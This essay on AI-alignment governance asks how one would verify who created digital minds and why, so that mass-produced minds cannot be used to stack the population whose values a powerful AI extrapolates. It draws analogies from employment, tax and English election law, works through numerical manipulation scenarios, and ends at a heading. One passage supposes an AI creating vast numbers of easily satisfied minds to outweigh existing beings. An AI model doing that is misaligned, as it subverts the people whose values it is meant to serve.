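# Verifying who made a digital mind and why, when motives are mixed and creation passes through intermediaries

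## Why a digital mind's origin might matter to whose values count

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers and might have moral or political standing. The term covers AI systems and emulations, which reproduce a particular human brain in software. Whether any existing system qualifies is disputed, but the possibility raises a problem for one family of proposals about very powerful AI. Under these proposals, the designers have the AI work out what a population would want after better information and longer reflection, combine the answers, and act on the result, rather than giving it a list of values. Every member of the population then has some influence over what the AI does, so anyone who can create new members can use them to change what it does.

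One defence is to check, before counting a mind's values, who made it, why, and from what earlier mind. Whoever checks would have to rely on whatever evidence exists, and the creators would often have a motive to hide the answer.

### Extrapolated volition and its base

Later writers on this problem start from a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He begins with a man named Fred, who picks box A because he believes it holds a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. There is a clear sense in which Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in that sense his volition. Extrapolated volition extends the idea much further, to what a person or group would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later encyclopedia-style page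 about the proposal, gives the examples of a man bent on revenge who would give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations, and a campaigner against green shoes who would stop on seeing how much of the campaign came from bitterness.

The AI would run this extrapolation on models of people's minds, not on the people themselves, and then look for agreement. The extrapolated minds might nearly all want not to be turned into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI would act only on the wishes they share.

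The extrapolation base is the set of minds whose values go into the procedure. Yudkowsky's base is humanity as it exists when the AI starts. He wanted a starting point that gave programmers no more say than anyone else and gave nobody a reason to fight over the initial settings. He also expected that the base could be revised. The extrapolated majority could choose in a later round to extend citizenship to chimpanzees.

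Arbital gives the fuller defence, in replies to people who would include all mammals, all sapient life or the dead. If humans would want animals in the base after enough reflection, their extrapolated volitions can bring animals in, whereas a designer who includes them from the start may lock in a mistake. Nobody knows what an extrapolated squirrel or wasp would want. The strongest reply is political. Living humans are the ones who can support or obstruct the project, and "everyone now alive" is a Schelling point, an option people can converge on without negotiating because it stands out. Small children and uncontacted tribes cannot obstruct anything, but they are included too, because leaving out powerless living people seems unfair and would complicate a simple boundary.

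A commenter on the same page doubts that the boundary stands out, since one could as easily weight people by their present influence, count everyone who has ever lived, or count future generations. Giving all living people equal weight would also reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, which makes it a poor way to win their cooperation.

A base limited to existing humans gives a manufacturer of minds nothing to gain, but Yudkowsky designed the base so that it could later be opened to others, which would end that protection. Emulations would test the limit even before then. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that an emulation can amount to the survival of the person whose brain it reproduces. If so, an emulated human has a fair claim to be an existing human, and a second copy of the same emulation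 has at least an arguable one.

### Cheap copies and chosen values

In an earlier draft paper, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that software can be copied exactly and quickly wherever there is hardware to run it, so population changes that take humans several centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime. A human pregnancy takes nine months and produces an infant, whereas a copied mind is mature at once and already holds the opinions of the mind it was copied from. Digital minds could therefore outnumber humans in a relatively short time.

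Designers could also choose what such minds want. Shulman and Bostrom give deliberately trivial examples: a mind whose preference is that at least fourteen stars exist, or that someone presses a particular red button at least once. A designer who can instil those preferences can presumably instil a moral or political view, though a complicated view may be harder to get right. Bostrom and Shulman note that AIs whose goals make no reference to themselves keep the same goals when copied, so copying one successful design yields a population with identical goals. Human parents need far longer to raise a dozen children, who often don't share their politics.

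In a hypothetical population of 1,000,000 humans, 480,000 hold some value V. A firm then makes 100,000 companion minds that all hold V, 60,000 to fill customers' orders and 40,000 that no customer ordered. If the extrapolation base admits every companion on equal terms, V's share rises from 48% to 52.7% (580,000 of 1,100,000) without any human changing their mind.

The firm made more minds than V needed for a majority. A group with share *s* of a population of *N* gains a majority once it adds more than *N*(1 − 2*s*) like-minded members, which here means more than 40,000. The 60,000 ordered companions alone would lift V to 50.9%, while the 40,000 without customers alone would produce an exact tie. A screener (whoever applies a test of origin and must decide on the evidence) could therefore exclude every companion that nobody ordered and still leave V in the majority. Even a large human majority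 offers little protection, because a single holder of V could gain a majority by adding fewer than one new mind for each person already in the population.

Counting individuals is a simplification, because extrapolated volition need not be a majority vote. Yudkowsky wrote that a weak and muddled preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one among 10%. Later in the same essay he made that rule optional, and elsewhere he speaks loosely of majorities deciding, so he does not settle on a formula there. The Arbital account describes Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which a faction can use most of its limited influence on the issue it cares about most.

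Rules like these change what a manipulator would build without removing the incentive to build it. If strength of preference counts, a few minds with very strong preferences might count as much as many with mild ones. This approach is less certain to work than making more minds. Shulman and Bostrom observe that comparing strength across minds requires a common scale, and that several ways of setting the scale give each agent roughly equal say.

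A bargaining rule could be worse than a vote. In 2023, Yudkowsky added a note to the Arbital page, crediting Thomas Cederborg, about a version of the parliament in which negotiation starts from each agent having an equal chance of becoming dictator. Agents who sincerely want to ruin things for everyone else do very well under this rule. If hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good, 1% of the population can extract the entire future in exchange for doing no harm. In the companion case, 1% is about 10,100 new minds, roughly a tenth of the firm's output.

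The companion case also assumes that V survives extrapolation. If the companions hold V only because they don't know some inconvenient fact, they would give it up on learning more, and the firm would gain nothing. This is an obstacle for a careless manipulator, but a careful one would try to make minds that still endorse V after learning everything relevant.

### Existing proposals

Bostrom and Shulman offer a list of propositions tentatively, without officially endorsing them, and two bear directly on this problem. The first is that once it becomes possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. The second is that copies resulting from illegal mass-replication might face limits on their political power that similar minds with a different history do not face. These limits would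 reduce the incentive to make such copies and soften the consequences when somebody does.

Illegal creation is an imperfect proxy for what would worry a defender of the base. A pirate who copies minds to sell their labour breaks the law with no political aim, and the copies are victims of the crime. Bostrom and Shulman themselves compare such piracy to kidnapping and human trafficking. The measure would also miss a movement that mass-produces supporters where the law permits it. The proposition therefore works only alongside the first one, with a law that already prohibits the right kinds of creation.

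Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, identifies the same danger through a general taxonomy. An AI that acts on a society's combined values depends on decisions about standing (who counts), measurement (how to find out what they value) and aggregation (how to combine the results). Designers have to make these decisions themselves, since using the combined values to decide whose values to combine would be circular. They can do so dishonestly, by giving standing only to allies, asking loaded questions or gerrymandering. Once the design is fixed, other people can still manipulate its inputs by killing rivals, which changes who has standing, or forcibly assimilating them, which changes the values the AI measures.

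Baum lists creating new moral subjects, alongside killing, as a way to influence who has standing after the rules are in place. His human precedents are Israel's fertility policy, aimed in part at keeping a Jewish majority, and forced sterilisation in many countries. He adds that if AI systems gain standing, mass-producing them could be as simple as copying software onto new hardware.

Baum defines manipulation broadly, as any action that alters the combined values so that the outcome suits the actor better. Taken literally, this includes the companion firm if it happens to favour V, even if it thought only about sales. It also includes teaching ethics, which Baum regards as a good manipulation, and he concludes that designers need a separate standard for telling good manipulations from bad ones. His remedies range from law enforcement against the bad ones to AI systems whose ethics do not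 depend on a population's values, but none of them is a method for establishing why somebody made a mind.

Yudkowsky wants an AI to extrapolate the values of a small group, but Adrià Moret argues in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that the group should extend to every being with a non-negligible chance of sentience, including digital minds. Moret compares leaving them out to extrapolating the values of only men, or of only the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. The excluded beings would have to hope that the included ones turn out to care about them. Moret thinks this is especially unlikely for digital minds, which are socially and psychologically distant from humans and easy to create in enormous numbers.

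An open base, in which new minds' values also count, needs some answer to the mass production of minds. Moret offers one for the case where the AI itself is the manipulator. An AI instructed to satisfy all the beings who will exist after it acts could create vast numbers of digital minds with easily satisfied wishes, which would together outweigh everyone else's. Moret instead has the AI act, at each moment, on the extrapolated volitions of the beings who exist at that moment. New minds join the base as soon as they exist, but the present members in effect decide which minds come to exist, and their extrapolated selves understand what admitting a new mind entails.

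That addresses an AI adding minds to its own electorate. It does much less about the companion firm, whose 100,000 minds may already exist when the AI first counts. Those minds would then be among the members who decide about later arrivals. Moret proposes no test of purpose or lineage that would exclude them.

These works say almost nothing about how anyone would verify a creator's purpose or a mind's ancestry. Bostrom and Shulman come closest, suggesting that a digital inspector could audit private hardware, report whether criminal activity is under way, and discard its memories of everything else. Such an inspector might establish what is running on a machine, but why somebody started it is a different kind of fact. Anyone who wants to screen digital minds by origin has to borrow methods from legal tests of purpose and from research into the origins of AI models, and neither field developed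 its methods for this task.

### Purpose tests and lineage tests

Under a purpose test, the screener excludes or discounts a mind if its creator made it to shift the combined values. The creator is the person, organisation or AI system responsible for the mind's existence, number or values. Under a lineage test, the screener excludes, discounts or groups minds according to what they were copied, trained or derived from, whatever the purpose. The two tests will often give the same result, since the easiest way to make many minds that share a value is to copy one of them, but either test can count against a mind when the other does not.

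Suppose a political movement wants more weight for a value V and commissions 50,000 minds from hundreds of unrelated developers, each of whom starts from scratch. The minds share no ancestor, so a lineage test for large families of copies finds none. All 50,000 fail a purpose test if the screener can prove what the movement intended.

Suppose a hospital network is short of nurses and makes 50,000 copies of one excellent digital nurse. The nurse holds V, and nobody involved has considered the extrapolation base. A purpose test would admit all the copies, but a lineage test might discount them or count the whole family once. Innocent cases like this could still change the result substantially. Bostrom and Shulman warn that unregulated evolutionary dynamics would override the values of existing electorates in favour of whatever reproduces best in the very short run. A purpose test would not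 prevent this, because it can happen without anyone intending it.

Grouping copies also has a philosophical appeal. Shulman and Bostrom remark in a footnote that it may be unclear whether an exact or nearly exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the person it was copied from. If it is another instance, counting the nurses once is correct and takes nothing from anyone. That view becomes harder to defend as the copies go to different wards and accumulate different memories.

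Both tests face an objection from equality, because both can treat two minds differently when only their histories differ. Bostrom and Shulman recommend considering a Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, which they credit to earlier papers. ("Ontogeny" here means how a being came into existence.) Under this principle, two beings have the same moral status if they function alike, have identical conscious experience, and differ only in how they came to exist. The interests of each then matter for that being's own sake, and to the same degree. The principle is mainly meant to stop digital minds from becoming an abused lower caste.

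Bostrom and Shulman nonetheless leave room for unequal political treatment, because equal moral status does not require identical treatment in every respect. A doctor may give a life-saving treatment to the younger of two patients because that patient has more to gain from it. Parents owe their own child things that they do not owe other children of equal status. Similarly, there can be overriding practical reasons for the law to distinguish between beings of equal status. Their own example is the limit on illegally mass-produced copies. The copies' pains and hopes would count in full, but their votes would not, because counting them would give people an incentive to make more copies.

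That separation is clearer for an election than for an extrapolation base. Someone without a vote can still be protected by courts, a constitution and sympathetic neighbours. In a world run by an AI that acts only on the values in its base, a mind outside the base has only the protection that the members' extrapolated values happen to give it, and Moret objects to this dependence. Excluding a blameless mind is therefore more serious than denying someone a vote, which strengthens the case for rules that can be applied without knowing the mind's full ancestry or its creator's purpose, if any such rule can work.

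Two companions from the same production run at the companion firm may be identical except that one went to a waiting customer and the other did not. By the ontogeny principle, they have the same moral status. A purpose test applied to each mind separately might count the first and exclude the second. If the test is applied to the whole run, it must treat them alike, and the screener must then identify the run's purpose.

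## What a purpose test has to prove when a creator had several aims

Suppose the directors of the companion firm wanted both to make money and to help V prevail. They would have made the 60,000 ordered companions for the money alone. They made the other 40,000 to give V more weight, and their faint hope of selling them later would not have justified the cost. They gave V to all 100,000 to help it prevail, since the customers had asked for good company and expressed no view about V. Even if a screener could establish these facts, which is a separate problem, the screener would still need to know how large a part the wish to shift the combined values must have played before a mind loses its place in the extrapolation base.

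Lawyers have long argued over similar questions about dismissed employees, taxpayers and voters. The legal rules in those areas were not designed for digital minds, so they apply to the companion firm only by analogy, and the analogy is poor in some places.

### Five standards, from the hardest to prove to the easiest

Under a sole-purpose test, the screener excludes a mind only after showing that its creator wanted nothing from it except its effect on the combined values. American federal courts apply such a rule to people who add a federal claim merely to get into a federal court. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977) restates the rule that a court can hear the case unless the federal claim is clearly immaterial and "made solely for the purpose of obtaining jurisdiction". A claimant with a weak but real grievance passes this test.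 The companion firm would pass too, because it had some hope of selling even the surplus minds. The screener would exclude nobody, and V would keep its 52.7%. Any creator who knows the rule can satisfy it by giving each mind a small job, so the rule would catch only careless manipulators.

A predominant-purpose test requires the screener to show that the wish to shift the result outweighed the creator's other aims. American courts use a version of it for electoral districts. In *Miller v. Johnson* (1995), the Supreme Court required challengers to prove that race was the predominant factor in a legislature's decision to put a significant number of voters inside or outside a district. In the companion case, the result depends on whether the screener judges the whole production run or the surplus separately. Sales explain most of the run, so judging it as a whole excludes nobody, while judging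 the surplus separately excludes 40,000 minds and leaves V with 50.9%. If screeners judge whole runs, a firm could hide a political batch inside a larger commercial one.

But-for causation replaces the weighing of motives with the question of whether the same thing would have happened without a given purpose. The Supreme Court adopted a test of this kind in the case of Doyle, an untenured teacher in Ohio. He had quarrelled with a colleague and with cafeteria staff, and had made an obscene gesture to two girls. He then told a radio station about the principal's memo on teachers' dress. The school board declined to rehire him, citing both the gesture and the radio call. The trial court ordered the board to take him back because the call was protected speech and had played a substantial part in the decision.

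The justices unanimously rejected that reasoning because a rule based only on whether the call played a part could leave Doyle better off than if he had never made it. Under their two-step test, the employee must first show that protected speech was a motivating factor. The employer can then win if it shows by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that it would have made the same decision without the speech. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mount Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle (1977)* describes this same-decision defence as still significant.

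The principle of leaving people no better and no worse off suits an extrapolation base. If the aim is to undo manipulation, V should end up with exactly the weight it would have had without the manipulation. A screener following Doyle's case would first show that the directors' wish to help V was a motivating factor. The firm could then answer that it would have made the 60,000 ordered companions anyway, but it could not say the same about the surplus. The screener would exclude the 40,000 surplus minds, and V would still have a 50.9% majority.

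The U.S. Supreme Court's *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989) explains what such a defence requires. Ann Hopkins was the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership at an accounting firm, which put her candidacy on hold. The trial judge found that the partners had genuine concerns about how she treated staff, but also that some of their remarks came from sex stereotypes. One partner had advised her to "walk more femininely". Justice Brennan, writing for four of the nine justices, held that such an employer must show that the legitimate reason alone would have led it to the same decision, not just that it might have acted on a good reason. To defend its surplus, the companion firm would therefore have to show that its own directors would have kept 40,000 companions in stock, not just that a sensible company might have.

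Brennan's justification for shifting the burden fits digital minds less well. Quoting an earlier labour case, he reasoned that an employer who acts on a forbidden motive creates the risk that nobody can separate the motives afterwards, and should bear that risk. This protected Hopkins, the person who had lost something. But if a screener puts the burden on the creator, the mind bears the loss whenever the creator argues badly, goes bankrupt or no longer cares. A fairer procedure would let the mind, or someone acting for it, raise the same-decision defence.

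The opinion also gives a reason to demand stronger proof from the screener. The lower courts had required the accounting firm to prove its defence by clear and convincing evidence, and the U.S. Supreme Court reduced this to a preponderance of the evidence. Brennan noted that courts ordinarily reserve the higher standard for unusually coercive government action against an individual, such as deportation or taking away citizenship. Removing a mind from the base that guides a very powerful AI is closer to taking away citizenship than to awarding damages.

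Tax law has a purpose test that does not require a finding about what would otherwise have happened. Countries sign treaties to avoid taxing the same income twice. In treaty shopping, a company from a third country sets up a subsidiary in a treaty country to obtain tax relief meant for others. The OECD's *Articles of the Model Convention with respect to Taxes on Income* (2017), a template for such treaties, addresses this with a principal purposes test in Article 29(9). A tax authority can refuse the relief if it is reasonable to conclude that obtaining it was one of the principal purposes of the arrangement. The taxpayer can still keep the relief by establishing that it accords with the object and purpose of the treaty's provisions.

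The United Nations (2023) reproduces the OECD's commentary on this clause for its own model treaty. According to the commentary, obtaining the relief need not be the sole or dominant purpose. A taxpayer therefore gains nothing by proving an equally important commercial reason. But obtaining the relief is not a principal purpose if it was not a principal consideration and would not have justified the arrangement.

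For the companion firm, the result depends on what counts as the arrangement. If it includes designing the minds as well as producing them, V's success was clearly one of the principal purposes, and the screener excludes all 100,000. If the screener considers only the decision to fill existing orders, the political aim may have been incidental, and the screener excludes only the surplus.

A purpose test would also benefit from the exception for a treaty's object and purpose. Suppose a company unlawfully deletes 10,000 digital minds and a court orders it to restore them from backups so that their values count again. The judge openly intends to change the combined values, but the change restores the group whose values should be counted. Without an exception, the test would exclude the victims again because of the judge's intent.

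Such an exception needs careful drafting. *The Signalling Function of Article 29(9) of the OECD Model* discusses a reading under which the treaty's object and purpose matter only where the taxpayer had the forbidden purpose, because the clause mentions them only there. Under that reading, interpreters of every other provision could rely only on its wording and, at most, its context and history. The drafters of a purpose test could avoid this problem by stating the aims of the base once, for all its rules.

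The easiest standard to meet requires only that a purpose contributed to the decision. Hopkins argued for this standard, under which an employer breaks the law whenever sex plays any part in a decision, and proof that the decision would have been the same can only reduce what the employee recovers. Brennan did not go that far, but he clearly defined a motivating part. Sex played a part if the employer, asked for its reasons at the moment of the decision, would have included sex in a truthful answer. The companion firm's directors, answering truthfully, would mention V for both batches, so the screener would exclude all 100,000 minds and V would return to 48%.

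Congress moved towards Hopkins's position two years later. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, an employer breaks the law if a trait such as sex was a motivating factor in a decision, even if other factors were too. An employer who proves that it would have made the same decision anyway avoids damages and an order to hire or reinstate the employee. A court can still declare the conduct unlawful, forbid it in future and award legal fees.

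That division would help in screening, where the creator and the mind are different parties. Proof that a purpose contributed could be enough to fine the companion firm or stop its next production run. Excluding a mind, which has done nothing wrong, could require proof that the purpose made a difference.

| Standard | What the screener must show about the wish to shift the result | Companions excluded | V's share |
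|---|---|---|---|
| Sole purpose | The creator had no other aim | None | 52.7% |
| Predominant purpose | It outweighed the other aims | None, or 40,000 if the surplus is judged separately | 52.7% or 50.9% |
| But-for cause of existence | Without it, the minds would not exist | 40,000 | 50.9% |
| One of the principal purposes | It was among the main reasons | 40,000, or 100,000 if design counts as part of the arrangement | 50.9% or 48% |
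| Any contributing purpose | It played some part | 100,000 | 48% |

### The English law against multiplying votes

Election law offers a closer parallel than employment or tax law, because English politicians used to create voters. For centuries the right to vote in many places depended on owning property, so an owner could create voters by dividing one property among several people. Parliament tried to stop this in 1696 with the *Parliamentary Elections Act 1695*, which voided any transfer of land or houses made "in order to multiply Voices" or to divide an interest among several people so that they could vote.

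That is a purpose test, and the wording does not settle how it applies to mixed motives. A seller who wanted both a good price and a friendly voter certainly sold partly to multiply votes. The same section contains two rules that require no inquiry into motive. A trustee or mortgagee could vote only if he actually possessed the property or received its rents, and no house could give more than one vote.

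Later practice suggests that people who acquired a real interest in property often kept their votes, even when everybody knew why they had acquired it. Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, reports a question from a Mr Cole about Exeter, where somebody had created 32 rent-charges (rights to regular payments out of a property) on a single house. Cole called this a wholesale manufacture of votes and an evasion of the 1696 law. The Home Secretary, Assheton Cross, replied that the revising barrister, who checked the voters' list, had allowed the votes in 1877. Cross concluded that they were legal. He disliked such votes but saw no pressing need to change the law.

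This is weak evidence of what the law required. Cross admitted that he had not looked into the facts, and he inferred legality from one official's unexplained decision. The barrister may have thought the rent-charges were genuine and the motive therefore irrelevant, or he may have lacked proof of the motive.

The freehold land societies show the scale of the practice better. A man who owned freehold land worth forty shillings a year could vote in a county election. From 1847, societies bought estates at wholesale prices, divided them into plots of the qualifying size and distributed them to members by ballot. By the end of 1852 there were about 130 societies, and they had allotted some 19,500 freeholds. J. Ewing Ritchie's contemporary account *Freehold Land Societies* openly calls the movement "primarily" political. Its founder, James Taylor, also promoted the societies as a safe place for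 working people's savings, and members did receive land for their money.

The 1696 Act, read strictly, would have voided many of these transfers, yet the societies advertised openly and both main parties sponsored them. At least in practice, a real purchase seems to have mattered more than the reason for it.

A screener could borrow that approach and ask whether a mind leads a real life, whatever its creator hoped to gain. That test would pass companions living with customers and fail stored copies that have never run. But it is much easier to meet with software than with land. The societies had to find and persuade each new freeholder and sell them a plot, so they needed about five years to allot fewer than 20,000 plots. The companion firm could start its 40,000 surplus minds in an afternoon and give them something to do.

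The societies also could not decide what their members believed. They could only recruit sympathetic people, whereas the companion firm installed V. And the members existed before they joined. When a barrister struck a man's name off the list, the man went back to being a citizen without a vote, but a companion has no earlier position to go back to.

Some vote-making had a respectable aim as well. The UK Parliament's *Dodford and the Chartist Land Plan* describes a scheme by the Chartist leader Feargus O'Connor to enfranchise working-class people by giving them enough land to qualify for the vote. He did this because he thought the existing rule was unjust. Someone who makes digital minds to get digital interests represented might give the same reason. The parallel is imperfect because O'Connor was helping people whom the rule already excluded, while someone who makes new minds increases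 the number of those affected.

### Existence, number, values and timing

The but-for test gave V a majority even though it removed every mind the firm had made for V's sake. The result looks odd because the test covered only why the minds existed, and a creator's purpose can also explain other things about them.

A purpose may explain how many minds there are without explaining why any particular one exists. If the directors had cared only about money, there would have been 60,000 companions, but because the companions are identical, no one can tell whether a given one would have been among them. The screener can avoid an arbitrary choice by admitting all 100,000 at a weight of 0.6 each. V's share is then 50.9%, the same as if the screener had removed 40,000. This treats identical minds identically, in keeping with Bostrom and Shulman's principle against discrimination by origin, but it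 gives every companion less weight than a human.

A purpose test needs a separate question about values. In the companion case, the firm would have made the ordered minds anyway but would not have given all of them V. Suppose it had instead left their values alone and they had divided as the humans do. Then 28,800 of the 60,000 would hold V. With all 40,000 surplus minds also holding V, its total would be 548,800 out of 1,100,000, or 49.9%. V would narrowly miss a majority before any screening, and removing the surplus would bring it back to exactly 48%. A test of whether the minds would have existed anyway therefore works well when the creator has manipulated only their number, but it misses a creator who makes the usual number and chooses their values.

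The obvious repair is to ask a second but-for question: would these minds hold V if nobody had wanted to shift the result? This is hard to answer because a designer has to give a mind some values or some process for acquiring them. Without the directors' politics, the firm might have used whatever values were cheapest to train, or matched each companion to its customer. Suppose 60% of the customers hold V and would have preferred companions who agree with them. Then 36,000 of the ordered companions would have held V without anyone intending to shift the result. Counting the ordered companions that way and excluding the surplus gives V 48.7%. Excluding all 100,000 gives V 48%, slightly less than it would have had if the firm had only been serving its customers.

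Neither correction is fair to an individual companion. Exclusion ignores it. Counting it as though it held some other value corrects the total, but the AI would then be acting on a preference the companion does not have. A companion could also object that V is its own value now, much as a person raised in a religion can hold it sincerely. This objection has force against calling V inauthentic but less against a rule about influence, because the screener can accept that the companion sincerely holds V and still deny the firm the benefit of having put it there.

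Finally, a purpose may explain only the timing of minds' creation. Suppose the firm had scheduled 30,000 of its ordered companions for the year after the AI's first count and brought them forward to help V. Without the directors' politics, they would still have existed, but too late for that count. If the screener excludes them along with the surplus, V has 510,000 of 1,030,000, or 49.5%, so the schedule change alone can decide who has the majority.

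Parliament's *Freeman (Admission) Act 1763* dealt with a similar trick. In some towns the members of the corporation, called freemen, could vote, and corporations had been admitting new freemen to influence elections. The Act made new freemen wait twelve months before voting, so courts did not have to work out why a town had admitted them. Anyone who voted early was fined £100, and officials who falsified the date of an admission were fined £500.

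A waiting period is much easier to apply than a purpose test, but it stops only creators who are in a hurry. A firm that knows the date of the count can create its minds a year and a day ahead. An innocent mind subject to a one-year wait loses only a year of influence if the AI keeps updating its base, as Moret proposes, but is permanently excluded if the AI counts only once and the mind misses that count.

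### When either motive would have been enough

But-for tests have a well-known difficulty with overdetermination, where each of several causes would have been enough on its own. To see how this arises, suppose a batch of minds is worth *s* to its creator in sales and *p* as a way of shifting the result, and costs *c* to make. The creator makes the batch if *s* + *p* ≥ *c*. The purpose of shifting the result is a but-for cause of the batch if *s* + *p* ≥ *c* but *s* < *c*.

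Suppose a batch costs 10. If *s* is 8 and *p* is 3, politics is the smaller motive, but the creator would not have gone ahead without it, so a but-for test excludes the batch and a predominant-purpose test admits it. If *s* is 11 and *p* is 12, politics is the larger motive, but the creator would have gone ahead for the sales alone, so the predominant-purpose test excludes the batch and the but-for test admits it. The order of the five standards is therefore only a rough guide to which one excludes more minds.

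In the second batch, sales are not a but-for cause either, since 12 is also more than 10. Brennan made this point against the dissent with an example from physics in which two forces push an object and either alone would have moved it. If only but-for causes count, neither force caused the movement, which he thought absurd. He therefore treated a motive as playing a part whenever the employer relied on it at the time. But he let the employer escape liability by proving that the other motive would have been enough on its own.

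For a screener, this may be the right outcome. If the firm would have made the same minds with the same values for the money alone, its politics added nothing to V's share. Excluding the minds would leave V with less than if the directors had been politically indifferent, the kind of overcorrection the U.S. Supreme Court wanted to avoid in Doyle's case. The directors may deserve blame for their intentions, which a fine could express, but the base would not need correcting.

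The defence has to cover both the minds' existence and their values. The companion firm can show that it would have made 60,000 companions just to sell them, but not that it would have given them V for that reason alone, because the customers did not ask for V.

A manipulator could also make a commercial motive appear sufficient. Suppose customers will pay 6 for a companion that costs 10 to make, and a political movement secretly pays the other 4. The firm's accounts show that revenue covers the cost, and every companion has a real customer. But part of that revenue came from the movement, which paid it to serve its own purpose. A screener who asks what would have happened without that purpose must also remove the subsidy, and the firm would not have made the companions for 6 each. If the money and orders pass through several firms, the screener must also decide whose purpose counts.

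Overdetermination can arise among manipulators as well as among motives. Suppose five firms, acting independently and only to help V, each make 20,000 V-holding minds. V again has 52.7%. Removing any one firm's minds would still leave V with 51.9%, so each firm can truthfully say that it did not decide the majority. A screener who asked whether a creator had changed the winner would have to excuse all five. It is better to ask whether the purpose produced the minds or their values, and here it produced all 100,000 minds.

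### Parents and teachers

Ordinary people also try to pass on their values. Many parents would be disappointed if their children rejected everything they believe in, and some have large families partly for the sake of a religion or a nation. Teachers hope to influence whole classes. If any contributing purpose is enough for exclusion, a consistent screener would have to exclude much of humanity. Baum's definition of manipulation is just as broad.

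One reply is that most parents do not have the relevant purpose. The purpose test concerns the wish to give a value more weight in the combined result, which is narrower than the wish that somebody should hold it. A mother who teaches her son to be honest wants him to be honest, and is not usually trying to raise the proportion of honest people. A customer who orders a companion that shares his politics may only want pleasant conversation. This answers the objection for the ordinary family, but not for a couple who have a sixth child because their movement has told them that people who have children will shape the future.

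A stricter standard helps with some of the remaining cases. Parents usually want a child for many reasons, and few would have stayed childless if they had cared nothing for politics, so nearly all their children would pass a but-for test of existence. Fewer would pass a but-for test of values, since many people would hold different beliefs if their parents had not cared what they believed. The values test is the best at catching the companion firm, but it also comes closest to catching ordinary upbringing.

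Defenders of a purpose test could argue that the firm has more control than a parent. Children argue back, meet other people and often change their minds, while the firm can check that each companion holds V before it leaves the factory. This difference is real, but it is a difference in what the creator can do, and a parent and a manufacturer may have exactly the same purpose. Someone persuaded by it has a reason to regulate the mass production of chosen values directly, without considering purpose.

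Parliament took a more practical course in 1763 by exempting anyone who became a freeman by birth, marriage or servitude (apprenticeship) from the waiting period. Some fathers and masters presumably had the next election in mind, but the exemption applied anyway, perhaps because raising a son or training an apprentice takes too long to be a useful way to swing a vote.

A purpose test could likewise exempt ordinary ways of bringing up a new mind. If a digital mind might raise a single successor over many years with as much care as a human parent, exempting only human births would conflict with the principle against discriminating by origin. An exemption for slow, individual upbringing would cover both kinds of upbringing. It would not cover the nurse copies from the hospital network, even though nobody made them for political reasons, so they would have to rely on the purpose test itself.

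## Gathering and weighing evidence of a creator's purpose

A screener has to use what the companion firm's directors wrote, spent and built to infer why they ordered 100,000 minds. Directors who know that an admission could keep those minds out of the extrapolation base will rarely write one down, so most of the evidence will be circumstantial. Each item will have a possible innocent explanation, and the screener must judge how likely the whole set would be if the innocent explanations were true.

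### Inferring purpose from circumstances

American courts face a similar problem when someone accuses a public body of discrimination. In *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Corp.* (1977), a nonprofit developer wanted to build racially integrated, low-cost housing in a Chicago suburb, but the village refused to change zoning that allowed only single-family homes. Minorities made up 18% of the area's population but 40% of the income groups eligible for the housing, so the refusal arguably hurt them more. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this effect did not prove discrimination. The challengers had to show that a discriminatory purpose was a motivating factor, and the opinion lists possible sources of evidence for such a purpose.

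The effect of the decision is a starting point, but it proves the forbidden purpose only in rare cases where nothing else could explain the pattern. A court can then consider the body's earlier decisions, the events leading up to this one, any departure from usual procedure, and whether the factors the body normally treats as important favored a different decision. It can also read what members said at the time, in minutes and reports.

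At the companion firm, the effect is that V now has a majority. That justifies an inquiry but proves little about purpose, since the hospital network's innocent copying could also change the result.

Internal statements are the best evidence. A message in which a director calls the surplus companions "votes" would be hard to explain innocently, although people do joke, and founders exaggerate their political plans to please political investors. A screener may also be freer than a court to question people. In Arlington Heights, the trial judge let the challengers ask board members what information they had, but not why they voted as they did. Judges are reluctant to question officials about motive because it intrudes on another branch of government, a concern that does not apply to the directors of a private company.

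The next evidence to examine is the specification of the minds' values. If it includes V, and V appears nowhere in the firm's customer research, somebody inside the firm probably added it. It would be more suspicious if the firm had paid to test whether V survives long reflection and exposure to opposing arguments, because a manipulator needs V to last and a customer who wants pleasant company seldom does. But a cautious developer might also want any value it installs to be stable.

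Making more copies than customers want is more suspicious for software than for ordinary goods. A carmaker keeps stock because cars take time to build, but a firm that can copy a mind in minutes has little commercial reason to make 40,000 companions before anyone orders them. It might have a reason if each companion needed weeks of individual training, or if the firm had rented hardware that would otherwise stand idle. If the firm's accounts show that its own analysts forecast the surplus would never cover its costs, the directors ignored what a business normally cares about most. The Supreme Court cites a comparable case from Lawton, Oklahoma, where the city refused to rezone a site for low-income housing. The surrounding land all had the zoning the builders wanted, and both the current and former planning directors testified that they knew of no planning reason to refuse.

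What timing shows about purpose depends on what the creator knew and when. The justices said they would have had "a far different case" if the village had always allowed apartments on the land and had changed the zoning on learning of the developer's plans. But the village had zoned the land for houses in 1959. For the companion firm, a screener should compare the date of the production order with the date the firm learned when the AI would do its count. If the directors placed the order two years before anyone announced the count, it means little that the last companions came off the line a week before the count.

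Departures from usual practice count as evidence only if the screener knows the usual practice. The challengers in Arlington Heights pointed out that nobody had asked the village's own planner about the rezoning. The justices found this curious, but the challengers had not shown what part the planner normally played, so the omission proved nothing. Many makers of digital minds will be new firms with no usual practice. If the companion firm skipped a financial review before ordering the surplus, the screener would want to know whether it had ever held one.

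The challengers lost. The village had followed its normal procedure, held two extra hearings, and applied the same policy to other applicants, and its minutes dealt almost entirely with zoning. A public body that was hostile to the housing, but kept to its routine and watched its language, could have produced much the same record.

### Whose purpose counts as the firm's

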